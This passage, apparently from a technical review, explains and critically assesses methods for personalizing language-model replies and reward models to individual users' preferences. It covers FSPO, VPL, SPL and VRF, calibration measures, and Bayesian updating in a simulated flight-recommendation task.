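It also cannot distinguish an unusual user from an inconsistent one, because both have high losses. Someone who answers at random has an average loss of at least 0.69 per comparison, whatever the model learns. Someone who makes the predicted choice 80% of the time has an average loss of 0.50 if the model is calibrated. In a batch of these two, the random user would get a weight of 0.55 and the consistent one 0.45, a mild distortion. If the model predicted the random user's choices with 90% confidence,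 that user's average loss would be 1.20 and the weights would be 0.67 and 0.33.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this problem in training methods that focus on the examples with the highest loss. They took a dataset about criminal reoffending, removed likely outliers and flipped 20% of the remaining labels. Ordinary training became only slightly worse, but the methods that favoured hard examples became much less accurate and less stable. Results in *One Adapts to Any* fit this pattern. Focusing on the hardest 10% of each batch, instead of the hardest half, lowered overall accuracy and did not help the worst-served users.

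As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues propose discarding a small fraction of the hardest cases and emphasising the remaining hard ones. When the cases are people, this could discard exactly those with rare but consistent tastes. Showing some users the same comparison twice would help to distinguish them from people who answer inconsistently, because a person with a rare taste should usually give the same answer again.

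Reweighting also gives every user the same starting point. If training users fall into two groups, with weights near 2 and −2, the best single starting point may lie between them and fit neither group. Some recommender systems therefore use more than one. The survey *Deep Meta-learning in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes the MPML method, which keeps several starting points and gives each new user the one that performs best on the support set after adaptation. Two other methods, MAMO and PAML, adjust the starting point to the user's profile or preferences. All three still learn their starting points from existing users, and Lee and colleagues warn that meta-learning may not perform well when an entirely new type of user appears.

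## Inferring preferences from examples in the prompt

An agent can also adapt to a new user without changing the model's weights. It puts a few of the user's past choices and the new request into the prompt, and the language model infers what the user would like. In the flight example, the prompt would list the three flights the user took and the ones they turned down, followed by the options for the next trip. Unlike MAML, which takes a training step for each new user, this method does all its training beforehand.

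Anyone can paste past choices into an ordinary chatbot's prompt, but the model has had little training in inferring one person's taste from a few choices. In-context meta-learning provides that training. Researchers show the model some of a user's choices, train it to predict another choice by the same user, and repeat this across many users.

### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced GPO, the forerunner of this approach. GPO leaves the language model unchanged and adds a separate network that predicts preferences. The network's input is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is the language model's numerical representation of a question and one of its possible answers, and y is that answer's popularity with a group. A group can be a country, a demographic or a single person.

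In each training step, Zhao and colleagues picked a group, randomly split its pairs into context and targets, and trained the network to predict y for the targets. They varied the number of context pairs so the network learned to work with few or many examples. They also removed the usual information about position, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

The tests used opinion surveys of 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. For groups absent from training, GPO's predictions scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method's on the US surveys and 8.4% higher on the international ones. With ordinary prompting, the language models' predictions fitted the US groups worse when the prompt included 15 or 20 example answers than when it included no information about the group. The researchers suspect that the format was too unlike the text the models had learned from. Fine-tuning the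 same models to use other groups' examples gave the second-best results on the US surveys, so the examples did contain useful information, but the models had needed practice in using it.

Those were small models from 2023, and larger ones make better use of examples. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had models guess, without training for the task, which of two replies a PRISM participant preferred. They used only pairs on which automatic judges disagreed. Adding some of the participant's earlier choices, with the model's own explanations of them, raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 54.4% to 57.8%. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B stayed at about 51.7%.

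GPO succeeded on surveys but not on chatbot replies. Ryan and colleagues tested it on new users from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. It predicted 54% to 58% of choices correctly, whereas a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons predicted 62% to 71%. The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, which was trained on the full datasets before any filtering. Still, this is another case where one model for everyone predicted real people's choices better than a personalized one.

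### How FSPO builds a training example

GPO can only score existing answers. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), short for few-shot preference optimization, trains a language model to write the personalized reply. The choices in the prompt are the support set, and a held-out comparison is the query set.

One simulated user is a 30-year-old Californian who puts family first. For the weekend, he would rather take his children to a museum than go on a bar crawl. A training example starts with this choice and a few others, then adds a new question, such as how to spend five days in Mexico, and two possible replies, such as a family trip to the Riviera Maya and the nightlife of Cancún. He prefers the family trip, so training makes that reply more probable in this context and the other less probable. Each time he comes up again in training, the example includes a new selection of his earlier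 choices.

The main version uses a loss from an existing method called IPO:

h = log [π(y₁ | x, C) / π₀(y₁ | x, C)] − log [π(y₂ | x, C) / π₀(y₂ | x, C)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

C is the list of earlier choices, x is the new question, y₁ is the reply the user prefers and y₂ is the one they reject. π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. h measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply, and the loss is lowest when h reaches a target set by the constant β.

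If β is 0.1, the target is 5. Suppose two users disagree about the Mexico trip. If a model ignores their earlier choices, it gives both users the same prediction, so raising h for one lowers it by the same amount for the other. Its average loss is lowest at h = 0, where the loss is 25 for each user. A model that uses the earlier choices can reach h = 5 and a loss of 0 for both. Pairs on which everyone agrees don't train the model to use earlier choices, because it can learn the common answer without them.

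### Describing the user before answering

FSPO has an optional intermediate step that Singh and colleagues call user description rationalization (RAT). The model first writes a description of the user based on the choices in the prompt, then answers the question using both the description and the original choices.

To train this step, the researchers sampled several descriptions from the model and used the one closest in meaning to the user's true description as the preferred example. Simulated users are created with a true description, but real people usually don't have one. After training, the model needs only the user's choices to write a description. An agent can store the description and reuse it for later questions, and the user can read it.

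### Generating over a million preferences

Singh and colleagues found no public collection of real preferences that was large and good enough for this training, so they used language models to generate 1.378 million examples for training and testing. The examples cover three tasks. In Reviews, users want positive or negative, and concise or verbose, reviews of films, books and shows. In ELIX, short for Explain Like I'm X, they want explanations that suit their education. Roleplay covers everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend, for 1,500 simulated people.

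Each Roleplay user begins as an age, a gender and a place, which a language model expands into a short biography. GPT-4o writes the questions, some general and others related to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement. For each question, a model lists several points of view, and a mixture of models writes replies that follow them. A language model then uses the biography to pick the reply this person would prefer.

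A biography often doesn't show which of two replies the person would prefer. If it doesn't mention diet, the labelling model might pick vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When the biography doesn't settle the choice, the model picks a reply at random and adds a detail to the biography that would lead to the same choice in future. The researchers also presented every pair of replies in both orders and discarded the pair if the model's choice changed.

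Singh and colleagues argue that the training data must be diverse across users and consistent for each user. They borrow the argument for diversity from robotics, where engineers randomly vary a simulator's settings so that real-world conditions fall within the range the robot has practised on. Consistency matters because a model can learn to use a user's earlier choices only if they help predict later ones. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because some overlap in preferences lets the model apply what it learns from one user to another.

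Their measurements show the process achieved both aims. The average similarity between replies to the same question fell from 0.94, for one model at its ordinary setting, to 0.71. The entropy of the labels, which measures their unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. That is roughly the difference between a user who makes the same choice 66% of the time and one who does so 97% of the time.

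There is less evidence that the model needs both properties, because the published ablations changed only the amount of data and the number of examples in the prompt. Using a tenth of the data lowered the Roleplay win rate from 82.6% to 70.1%, and using one example instead of eight lowered it to 65.7%.

### Results with simulated users

For the automatic tests, GPT-4o read the user's biography and chose between each method's reply and one from the original Llama 3.2 3B, the model that FSPO starts from. The table gives the percentage of wins, so 50% means no improvement over the original model. The ELIX column is for the harder version, with 550 users whose expertise varies by subject. The Reviews column is for users who combine traits that appeared only separately in training, such as concise and negative.

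| Method | Roleplay | ELIX | Reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population average, trained with IPO | 72.4 | – | – |
| Original model with examples in the prompt | 63.2 | 81.4 | 59.1 |
| Model trained with examples to imitate preferred replies | 62.8 | 82.9 | 70.7 |
| FSPO | 82.6 | 91.8 | 73.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 | – | 84.6 |
| Original model with the true biography | 90.9 | – | – |

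FSPO beats ordinary prompting on all three tasks, but training across users does not explain the whole difference. On Roleplay, a model trained across users to imitate their preferred replies did no better than the untrained model given the same examples. Learning from the rejected replies as well seems to matter a good deal. The population average reached 72.4% with no information about the user, so much of FSPO's lead over the original model probably comes from learning what simulated users generally like.

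These scores also favour methods trained on this data, because the same procedure labelled the training pairs and judges the outputs. A model can score well by learning which responses GPT-4o would pick for a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst, even if a real person fitting that description would choose differently.

### Results with real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through the crowdworking site Prolific, split evenly across genders and continents. Each participant chose between two replies to each of nine questions, and these choices became the examples in the prompt. The participant then chose between FSPO's reply and a baseline reply for each of 11 new questions. The researchers randomised the order and matched the replies for length, formatting and number of viewpoints.

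Participants preferred FSPO's replies to the original model's 68% of the time. They preferred FSPO's replies 72% of the time to those of a model fine-tuned without personalization on varied responses from the same dataset. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, although the significance test overstates the certainty because it treats each person's 11 choices as independent.

The paper's main figures are 87% for simulated users and 70% for real ones, but the first averages three tasks and the second covers only Roleplay. On Roleplay alone, compared with the same original model, the figure falls from 82.6% for simulated users to 68.2% for real ones. Writing descriptions raised the simulated figure to 90.3%, and Singh and colleagues do not specify whether the version they tested on real users also wrote them, so the drop may be larger.

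Some of this drop could come from participants answering inconsistently rather than from bad inferences. Suppose FSPO's reply suits the participant better 82.6% of the time, the same rate as with simulated users. If participants pick the more suitable reply 78% of the time, FSPO would win 68% of the comparisons. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the study cannot determine whether participants were inconsistent or FSPO infers real people's preferences less accurately.

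It is also unclear how much of the 68% comes from personalization, because participants never compared FSPO with the population average. Among simulated users, the population average had beaten the original model by a wider margin than FSPO's 68%. Shenfeld and colleagues' trial with volunteers also lacked a comparison with the population average.

The researchers could easily have added a control by showing participants some replies written for a different set of answers. Nine choices between two options allow 512 combinations, few enough that the researchers had prepared replies for all of them in advance. Byrne and colleagues ran the same kind of check by swapping users' histories.

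Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on real people's choices from PRISM. It predicted 82.8% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 61.7% for a population-wide model. That is far higher than the 65.2% Meta Reward Modeling reached on PRISM, and Singh and colleagues give few details of their test. PRISM participants rated several replies to the same message, so one possible explanation for the high score is that comparisons from a single conversation appeared both in the prompt and in the test. Until someone rules this out, the result is weak support for FSPO.

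### Objections to simulated users

Simulated users may be too consistent. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of user, and simulated users make the choice typical of their kind 97% of the time. After one choice, a model trained on them should assign a 97% probability to the kind of user that typically makes it. If real people make the typical choice only 75% of the time, that probability should be 75%, so the model will adapt too strongly to a single choice. Discarding pairs whose label changed when the two options were swapped probably makes this worse, since it removes many of the close decisions on which people waver.

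Studies of simulated users in conversation have found related problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulators were more cooperative and uniform than people, and rated the agent more favourably. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

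*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks too, including simulated behaviour that real users do not show. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several more studies in which simulated users were predictable and cooperative. FSPO's simulated users only choose between replies, so unrealistic messages do not affect it, but uniform choices and generous ratings could.

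Singh and colleagues' best defense of their simulated users is that real people preferred the answers of a model trained on them. This shows that the simulation is useful, but without a comparison with a population average, it is unclear whether the model learned to infer individual preferences. They recommend synthetic data mainly as a starting point that developers can supplement with real preferences as they collect them.

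Stereotyping is a separate worry, because every Roleplay biography starts from an age, a gender and a place. One of the paper's examples suggests that a video lesson would suit a younger cook, while a recipe book or a class might be better for an older one. Singh and colleagues respond that random choices fill the gaps in each biography, which in principle allows any combination of preferences, including ones the labelling model would not predict. They also print sample biographies to show the variety.

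This works for questions that the biography leaves open. When the labelling model treats age or gender as settling the answer, its assumption still determines the label. Random additions also do not reproduce the links between real people's tastes, which an agent with nine examples needs to predict anything the examples do not cover. The study reports only overall win rates, without the breakdown by age and continent that would show whether the model serves some groups worse.

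### What a written description loses and adds

With a written description, FSPO came within a point of the original model's win rate with the true biography. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model effectively recovers the biography, but their own example doesn't support this. The true user is a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and dark humour and values long-term financial security. The model's description omits the blog, the adventures and the humour. It adds a love of nature, an interest in environmental sustainability and a preference for relationships over possessions, none of which is in the biography. The user asked about volunteering, and the reply leads with community gardens and conservation work. A reply like this can still count as a win, because the win rate only measures whether it beats a generic reply.

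Ryan and colleagues' results suggest that descriptions also lose information about real users. Their method, SynthesizeMe, writes a description from a user's past choices and checks its reasoning against other choices by the same person. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 56.7% of choices with no information about the user, 53.7% with the description alone and 62.0% with selected past choices. Adding the description to those past choices did not improve accuracy. These figures have margins of error of about four points, but past choices also beat the description on PRISM, where the margins are much smaller.

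PRISM participants had also written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o mini compared these statements with the descriptions written by the largest model and rated 56% of the descriptions as strong matches for their own user. It also rated 46% to 47% as strong matches for a random user, which means many were general enough to fit almost anyone.

FSPO keeps the original choices in the prompt beside the description, so less information is lost. The description can still contain invented traits, and an agent that stores it will carry those traits into later answers unless the user reads the description and corrects them.

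## Measuring uncertainty about a user's preferences

A written description such as "prefers cheap flights" doesn't show whether it is based on three choices or thirty, and neither does a single set of component weights. Suppose one user took the cheaper of two flights in 2 out of 3 choices, and another did so in 20 out of 30. The best single estimate for both is a rate of two thirds. But if every rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user takes the cheaper flight more often than not is 69% for the first user and 96% for the second. To keep that difference, an agent has to store a distribution, meaning a range of possible preferences with a probability for each.

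### Few examples, varied preferences and noisy answers

An agent may be unsure because it has too few examples, as with the user who made three choices. It may also be unsure because the user's preferences vary with the situation, such as when someone takes cheap flights on holiday and fast ones for work. Or it may be unsure because the user's answers are noisy, and the same person chooses differently when shown the same two flights again.

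More examples help most when the agent has few. For the traveller who takes both holiday and business trips, more examples would only confirm the two-thirds rate, and the agent would need to know the purpose of the trip to predict the next choice. Noise in a person's choices also limits accuracy. If someone makes their typical choice 80% of the time, no agent can predict more than 80% of their choices, however well it knows them.

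An agent often can't tell from choices alone whether a person's preferences vary or their answers are noisy. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), 20 people compared designs for app screens. On pairs that divided the group, some participants switched their choice when the same or a similar pair came up again. The paper suggests that a person may notice layout at one moment and colour at another. An agent that knew what the person was looking at could predict the switch, which would otherwise look random. Some choices took seconds and others much longer, so decision time might help an agent decide which answers to give less weight. The paper's method weights all answers equally.

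### Variational Preference Learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which several later methods build on. VPL assumes that a hidden variable z, a list of numbers, represents how one user's preferences differ from another's. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z, which define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over possible users. A reward model then takes z as an extra input, r(x, y, z), and the Bradley–Terry model turns its scores into probabilities as before.

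Training adjusts both networks to maximise:

E[log P(user's choices | z)] − β KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, 1))

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution for the user, and N(0, 1) is the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in z. E is an average over values of z drawn from q, and it is higher when the model predicts the choices well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior, and β sets the size of this penalty. Together, the two terms favor a q that differs from the prior only as much as the comparisons justify.

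An earlier method, Distributional Preference Learning, estimated how widely a reply's scores would vary across users, but not where a particular user falls in that range. VPL estimates a distribution for each user.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users. In one dataset, each user judged replies by either helpfulness or honesty. A harder dataset added two more types of user, who judged by instruction-following or truthfulness. With the small language model GPT-2, VPL correctly predicted 75% of choices with two types and 61% with four, compared with 50% and 53% for the population average. The researchers had removed pairs of replies on which all users agreed, which left little that a population average could capture.

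### Posterior collapse

VPL can also fail to personalize because of posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same distribution for every user, usually the prior, and the reward model scores replies without using z. The scores then reflect the population's average preferences. The uncertainty estimates are also useless, because the variance is the same for a user with two comparisons as for one with eight.

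Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this problem when they trained VPL with Llama 3 models. They suggest two causes. Noisy comparisons between complex texts make z unreliable early in training, so the reward model learns to predict without it. The reward model can also make fairly good predictions from the complete prompt and reply alone. Once z no longer improves those predictions, the KL penalty pushes it back to the prior.

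Kim and Kim detected collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z whose means vary noticeably between users. On the data with four types of user, VPL had no active units at any of three penalty sizes (β), with either of two Llama models. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as the population average. Weakening the penalty did not reliably prevent collapse. With two types of user, VPL collapsed completely at the smallest β but not at the middle one.

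These results look worse than the original ones, but the tests were different. Kim and Kim used other language models. With two types of user, their population average predicted 62% of choices rather than 50%, so their users probably agreed with each other more often.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the term "posterior collapse" for a different, numerical failure. In two simulated control tasks, VPL's encoder started to output invalid numbers and training broke down. This is much easier to notice than an encoder that outputs valid but useless numbers.

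### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy starts with a fictitious user who answers every comparison the opposite way from a real user. The two sets of answers are equally strong evidence for opposite tastes, so a working encoder should reverse the sign of the mean and keep the variance the same. They observed this when VPL had not collapsed, whereas a collapsed encoder gave both users the same distribution.

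Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) adds a penalty that encourages this mirror image:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

μ and ℓ are the mean and the logarithm of the variance for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are the same quantities for the opposite user. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The penalty is therefore zero when the means are opposed and the log-variances are aligned. If both users get the same nonzero mean, it is 1. The constant η controls how much the variances matter.

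SPL also lets the distribution have several peaks by passing z through two transformations. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't represent the belief that someone is probably either a thrifty traveller or an evening traveller, but not something in between. Each transformation shifts z using the information that reverses when the answers are swapped, and stretches it using the information that stays the same. The reward model then uses z to scale and shift its representation of each reply, which makes it easier for the model to reduce the effect of z when z carries little information.

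With four types of user, SPL had 77% to 96% active units and correctly predicted 61.5% to 62.5% of choices, about five points more than VPL. With two types, SPL's advantage was only about one point. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels, accuracy fell only from 61.6% to 61.4%.

An encoder with active units responds to the user, but that response may not improve predictions. Adding only the swap penalty to VPL on the smaller Llama model raised active units from 0% to 46%, but accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.6%. When users supplied two to four comparisons instead of up to eight, VPL had 31% active units but only matched the population average, and SPL's lead over that average fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

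All of these users were simulated, and GPT-4's scores determined their choices. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested a VPL-style encoder with the swap penalty on answers to the World Values Survey from people in the United States and Britain. For people not in the training data, predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the person's own z than with someone else's. This is good evidence that z can carry information about real people, though the encoder had about 130 answers from each of them. When VISTA adapts a language model's answers to a person, it uses the mean of z and discards the variance.

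### From comparisons to a distribution over users

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* applies the idea to the weighted sum of shared components. Its method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), outputs a separate Gaussian for each comparison, based on the average of the two replies' representations and the difference between them. Each Gaussian has a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² in 64 dimensions. VRF then multiplies the Gaussians together, which gives another Gaussian for the user:

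1/σᵤ² = Σᵢ 1/σᵢ²

μᵤ = σᵤ² Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ²

Comparisons with a smaller variance get more weight in the estimate of the user's preferences, and each extra comparison reduces the estimate's variance. If each comparison has a variance of 1 in some dimension, the estimate has a variance of 1/3 in that dimension after three comparisons and 1/30 after thirty. A point estimate alone does not show this difference.

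The formula does not increase the uncertainty when comparisons conflict. Two comparisons with means of −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1, give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/2. Two comparisons that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 give the same result. The encoder can assign a large variance to a comparison that looks ambiguous, but it processes each comparison separately, so contradicting the others cannot raise a comparison's variance. Entering the same comparison twice also narrows the distribution as much as new evidence would.

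In the paper's examples, one PRISM user had only three comparisons, all consistent, and an average σᵤ of 0.75. Another had ten comparisons spread over five components and a σᵤ of 0.56, which was higher than that of a third user, whose ten comparisons were concentrated on two components. The paper attributes the difference between the two users with ten comparisons to varied preferences. According to the formula, the difference must come from the variances of the individual comparisons, and a few selected users aren't enough to show that varied preferences generally raise those variances.

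### Matching the user to shared components

Each shared component also has a Gaussian, with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. VRF gives a component more weight when its Gaussian is closer to the user's:

dₖ = (‖μᵤ − μₖ‖² + ‖σᵤ − σₖ‖²) / D

wₖ = exp(−dₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

dₖ is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, divided by the number of dimensions, D. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest component. Suppose there is one dimension, two components have means of 1 and −1 and equal standard deviations, and the user's mean is 0.5. With τ = 1, the weights are 88% and 12%.

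Those weights are the same whether the user's variance is 1/3 or 1/30, because σᵤ adds the same amount to both distances. Uncertainty about the user affects the weights only if the components have different widths. Even then, it favours components about as wide as the user's distribution and doesn't necessarily spread the weight more evenly.

During training, one extra penalty keeps the components apart, and another draws users' distributions towards them. The second replaces VPL's pull towards a single prior at 0. After training, VRF estimates a new user's weights in one pass through the encoder, without fitting. This takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the comparisons, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

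### When components disagree about a reply

For each pair of replies, component k gives a score gap Δₖ. VRF computes the weighted mean and variance of these gaps, then uses both in a variance-attenuated version of the Bradley–Terry model:

m = Σₖ wₖ Δₖ

v = Σₖ wₖ (Δₖ − m)²

P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

As in the ordinary model, σ(·) turns a score gap into a probability. The square root approximates the effect of averaging that probability over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v.

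Suppose a user puts equal weight on two components. If both give a gap of 1, then m = 1 and v = 0, and the probability is 0.73, as in the ordinary model. If the gaps are 3 and −1, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 4. The denominator becomes about 1.60, and the probability falls to about 0.65. The training gradient on the mean gap is also about a fifth smaller for this pair, so pairs on which the components disagree have less influence on training.

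The variance v measures disagreement between components, not uncertainty about the user. The user's σᵤ doesn't appear in the formula. Two users with the same weights get the same prediction, even if one has supplied three comparisons and the other thirty. If all the weight is on one component, v is zero and the prediction stays at full strength, even when that weight comes from a single comparison. But a user known to value both qualities equally still gets 0.65 in the example.

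The attenuation never changes which reply has the higher score, so it can only improve accuracy through its effect on training. That effect seems large, since training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.6 points across three datasets. VRF distinguishes three examples from thirty by multiplying the comparisons' Gaussians. Averaging them instead lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, the smallest drop from any change tested, so most of VRF's accuracy advantage doesn't depend on that step.

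### Accuracy for new users

The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over five runs. All the methods use the same small language model.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied users | PersonalLLM, least varied users | Reddit, 150 per training user | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population average | 90.5 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 86.9 | 91.5 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
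| PAL | 89.3 | 92.8 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 88.6 | 92.5 | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | 95.1 | 96.4 | 62.4 | 61.6 |

On PersonalLLM, the population average beats every personalized method except VRF. PReF, one of the methods it beats, predicted 94.4% of choices for users it had trained on but only 81.1% for the most varied new users. This gap suggests overfitting, since each new user supplied only nine comparisons. The population average's lead is surprising because PersonalLLM's simulated users are weighted sums, which should suit the personalized methods. Bose and colleagues had found LoRe well ahead of the population average on the same dataset, but with a different underlying model. This suggests that a personalized method's lead can depend on how good the shared model is.

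VRF's advantage is much smaller with real people. On PRISM, it led the population average by 1.4 points, and the two methods' standard deviations across runs were 0.5 and 0.9 points. Its lead over PAL, the next-best method on PRISM, was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new user had supplied only one comparison.

### Brier score and expected calibration error

Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it doesn't test whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Two common measures test this, and lower values are better for both.

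The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 73% scores 0.07 if the event happens and 0.53 if it doesn't. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |average outcome in b − average prediction in b|

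n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions of 85%, of which 75 come true, and 100 predictions of 65%, of which 65 come true. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. Uninformative predictions can also have a low ECE, so it helps to look at the Brier score as well.

The VRF paper compares its calibration with that of the population average, using ten bins and combining training users with new ones.

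| Data | Brier score, population average | Brier score, VRF | ECE, population average | ECE, VRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| PRISM | 0.240 | 0.224 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| Reddit, 100 per training user | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| Reddit, 150 per training user | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The clearest evidence comes from PRISM, where ECE fell by 68%, a large drop compared with the variation between runs. On the Reddit summaries with 150 comparisons per training user, ECE was slightly higher for VRF, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The researchers take the better result with 100 comparisons as a sign that VRF helps most when data are sparse. That is plausible, but two settings with such variable results are weak evidence for it.

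The paper also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing about users. A standard way to correct overconfidence is to divide every score by one constant chosen on held-out data, which requires no information about individuals. The paper doesn't compare VRF with a population average corrected this way, and it doesn't report calibration for VPL or the other personalized methods.

### Calibration for each user

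Good calibration on average can hide large errors for individuals. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to every prediction, and is right 90% of the time for half of its users and 50% of the time for the rest. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its expected calibration error is zero. For the second half of users, though, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

Checking a model's accuracy for each user separately takes more answers than most people give. PRISM users had about nine test comparisons each. If a model were right 70% of the time for a user, its observed accuracy over nine comparisons would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

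A practical compromise is to check calibration within groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every sufficiently large group that a given class of simple rules can pick out. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures this by computing ECE within each group and reporting the worst. For a personalized agent, an obvious way to group users is by how many comparisons they have supplied. If the agent were as confident after three comparisons as after thirty, its calibration error would probably be large for users who had supplied only three.

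The published calibration results for VRF are not broken down by σᵤ. The researchers divided new PRISM users into three groups by σᵤ and found that, in each group, VRF was more accurate than the other methods they compared. Testing σᵤ itself would require checking whether VRF makes more errors, or is more overconfident, for users with wider distributions.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tried correcting predictions for each person. The method deals with how people use a rating scale, since one person's 60 out of 100 may be another's 80. It fits a personal offset and slope that convert a shared reward model's scores into that person's ratings, then moves both towards the population's values. For the slope, the weight on the personal estimate is:

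ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimated slope. V falls as the person gives more ratings. If τ² is 1 and V is 6 divided by the number of ratings, the personal estimate gets a weight of 33% after three ratings and 83% after thirty.

On PRISM, this reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, compared with 23.7 when each person's fit ignored the population. The share of choices predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope leaves the order of two replies unchanged. The probabilities assigned to choices improved on average, but a minority of people with unusual offsets accounted for the gain, and the median change was close to zero. Much of the improvement in predicted ratings remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part came from learning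 who gives high marks rather than which replies they like.

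## Updating beliefs about a user from a series of choices

Variational methods have to learn a distribution over users from training data, but an agent that can list every kind of user it might meet can calculate that distribution exactly and revise it after each choice. Qiu and colleagues designed their flight task to make this possible, which gave them a standard to measure language models against.

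### The flight task

The task has five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. The simulated user then tells the assistant whether it was right and which flight they prefer.

Four hidden weights, one per feature, determine the user's choices. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 0 means the user doesn't care, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. Each feature has a value from 0 to 1, and the user chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum of features. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature.

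After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

### From choices to a recommendation

Suppose again that there are only thrifty and hurried travellers, in equal numbers. Thrifty ones take the cheapest flight 80% of the time, and hurried ones now take it 30% of the time. If a new user takes the cheapest flight, Bayes' rule gives:

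P(thrifty) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

A second choice of the cheapest flight raises this to 0.88. If the user takes a more expensive flight in the second round instead, the likelihoods are 0.2 and 0.7, and the probability falls to 0.43. With any number of types, the update after round i is:

P(θ | choices 1 to i) ∝ P(choice i | θ) × P(θ | choices 1 to i − 1)

Here θ is a possible set of weights, and ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to sum to 1. The order of the choices doesn't matter, because the final probability depends only on the product of the likelihoods and the original prior.

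To recommend a flight, the assistant considers every type that is still possible. It calculates each flight's expected utility, which is the flight's score for each type, weighted by that type's probability:

EU(flight) = Σ_θ P(θ) U(flight, θ)

Suppose thrifty travellers have a weight of −1 on price, hurried ones have a weight of −1 on duration, and neither cares about anything else. One flight is cheap and slow (price 0.1, duration 0.9), another is expensive and fast (0.9 and 0.1), and a third is in between (0.4 and 0.4). Before the user chooses anything, the flights' expected utilities are −0.5, −0.5 and −0.4, so the assistant recommends the third. After the user chooses the cheapest flight once, the expected utilities become −0.32, −0.68 and −0.40, so the assistant recommends the first.

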